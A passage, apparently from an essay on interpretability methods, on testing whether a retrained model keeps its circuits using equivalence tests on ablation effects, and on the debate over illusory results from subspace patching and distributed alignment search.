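When both models produce the same kind of output, a common unit is usually available. The effects of ablating activations are comparable across networks, even though the activations themselves may not be. For example, an increase of 2.0 in the logit difference between "great" and "terrible" multiplies the odds by about 7.4 in any language model.

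Measuring effects in output units leaves some problems unsolved. An effect of 2.0 is two thirds of a total preference of 3.0 but a fifth of a preference of 10, so it helps to report the share as well. The measured effect also depends on what the researcher replaces a head's output with, and no single logit difference captures the quality of a long answer. If researchers can't agree on an output to measure, a ranking may be the most they can defend, and their conclusions should then be about order.

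### A test for preservation

For a claim about strength, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Before measuring the new model, write down the claim, the interventions and the largest difference to ignore.
2. Plant a known change in a copy of the old model. For example, multiply one head's output weights by 0.8, which should reduce an effect of 2.0 to about 1.6 if later layers respond proportionally. If the test doesn't detect a change of this size, it isn't sensitive enough.
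3. Run the same comparison with a randomised copy of the model as a baseline.
4. Choose reviews from across each component's activation range in both models, not just the strongest-activating ones.
5. Measure signed effects on the same reviews in both models, including the effects of cutting important connections.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for each difference and compare it with the margin from the first step.

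The last step is an equivalence test. A small study can easily miss a large difference, yet researchers often conclude from a statistically non-significant difference that nothing changed. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends two one-sided tests instead. With a margin of 0.2, the first tests the hypothesis that the true difference is $-0.2$ or lower, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is 0.2 or higher. Both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between $-0.2$ and 0.2.

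Suppose a head had an ablation effect of 2.0 in the old model. These are some possible results for the new effect minus the old one:

| 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.12 to 0.02 | Supports preservation |
| −0.12 to −0.02 | The effect is slightly smaller, but the difference is within the margin |
| −0.5 to 0.4 | Inconclusive |
| −0.9 to −0.5 | The effect has changed by more than the margin |

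With an interval of $-0.5$ to 0.4, the new effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 2.4. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, since the interval includes zero. A tau of 0.98 doesn't help either. Each head belongs to only 143 of the 10,296 pairs, so this head could fall from first place to 104th and tau would still be 0.98 if all the others kept their order.

More data would narrow the interval. If the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 1 logit across reviews, about 15 reviews would give an interval as wide as $-0.5$ to 0.4, and about 550 would give one as narrow as $-0.12$ to 0.02. By the formula that Lakens gives, the company needs about 215 reviews for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

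*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses intervals that stay valid even if researchers check them repeatedly while adding data, so a company could stop collecting data as soon as the answer was clear. For circuits in GPT-2 small, its lower bounds on the share of behaviour recovered were 0.953 with seven heads and 0.966 with thirteen.

The margin should depend on what the company can tolerate, and *baymedr*, a paper on software for such tests, points out that choosing it is not a statistical question. If a shift of 0.2 would change the decision on too many reviews near the threshold, the margin should be smaller than 0.2. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect, but this gives smaller samples wider margins. With 16 reviews and a standard deviation of 1, the margin would be about 0.73 logits, so losing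 a third of the head's effect could count as no change.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results causes a similar problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from the data, so it treats them as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence. Kadu and colleagues registered their margins before testing 24 new prompts, but after an exploratory run. One margin was 0.10 logits, more than ten times the median of 0.007 in that run. All eight groups of prompts passed, which is unsurprising with such a wide margin, and the researchers consider their relative margin more informative.

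If the claim covers 20 heads, all of them have to pass. This doesn't increase the risk of wrongly declaring the whole set preserved, but it makes passing much harder. If each head has an independent 80 percent chance of passing, all 20 pass only about 1 percent of the time. Averages can hide opposite changes, so the company should also test important groups of reviews separately. The interval reflects only variation between reviews, so the company would have to retrain several times to claim that its retraining procedure preserves the mechanism in general.

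### When interventions mislead too

One might object that interventions are no more trustworthy than rankings. The best-known version of this objection, from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), concerns subspace patching, which replaces an activation only along a chosen direction. Researchers often find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended.

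Their toy example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$. The signal passes through the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, the hidden activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, exactly what the network would output for an input of 5. The patch works because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to switch on the second unit, even though neither unit normally carries the signal to the output.

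Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to matter little. Patching one trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch there is poor evidence that the layer had learned anything relevant. They do accept a direction in the residual stream as genuine. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, and by 127.5 percent after a similar removal.

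Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes are facts about how networks distribute information, and that even the toy network's third unit would fail the removal test. Part of that unit's direction doesn't affect the output, because changes in the second and third units can cancel. They calculate that with this part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

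Wu and colleagues' calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as is normal when patching along a direction, restores the output to 5, so the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects it, here $(0, 2, 1)$. Without rescaling, both directions fail. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two in this network, though not quite for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating whole heads and MLP layers as meaningful units.

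The two groups also disagree about measurement. Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent, or roughly 1.6 logits from an average of about 3.5, but it made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. They correctly point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. The reduction here was far larger than in that example, though, and counting changed answers, which is an ordinal measure, misses it.

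Newer work suggests that DAS's training objective explains much of the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. On film-review prompts in a small Qwen model, patching one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding larger effects. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept is somewhat inflated, since patching it gave 140.7 percent, while patching the whole residual stream at the same point gave 123.6 percent.

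Researchers don't yet know how often interventions work through unnatural pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30 percent for subject–verb agreement when they barred DAS from the main directions of variation and the direction it had originally found. These checks can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range, so the low figures don't rule out the problem.

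The objection is therefore strongest against trained directions and much weaker against replacing a whole head's output with its value on another real review, since that involves no training. But even this replacement can create a combination of activations that no review produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that whether this matters depends on the claim. An unnatural activation can change an intermediate step without affecting the output, which is a problem for a claim about that step but not for one about the output. The film company can guard against this by repeating its equivalence test with a second kind of replacement, such as each head's average output. If the effect stays within the margin under only one kind, the company should limit its claim to that kind.
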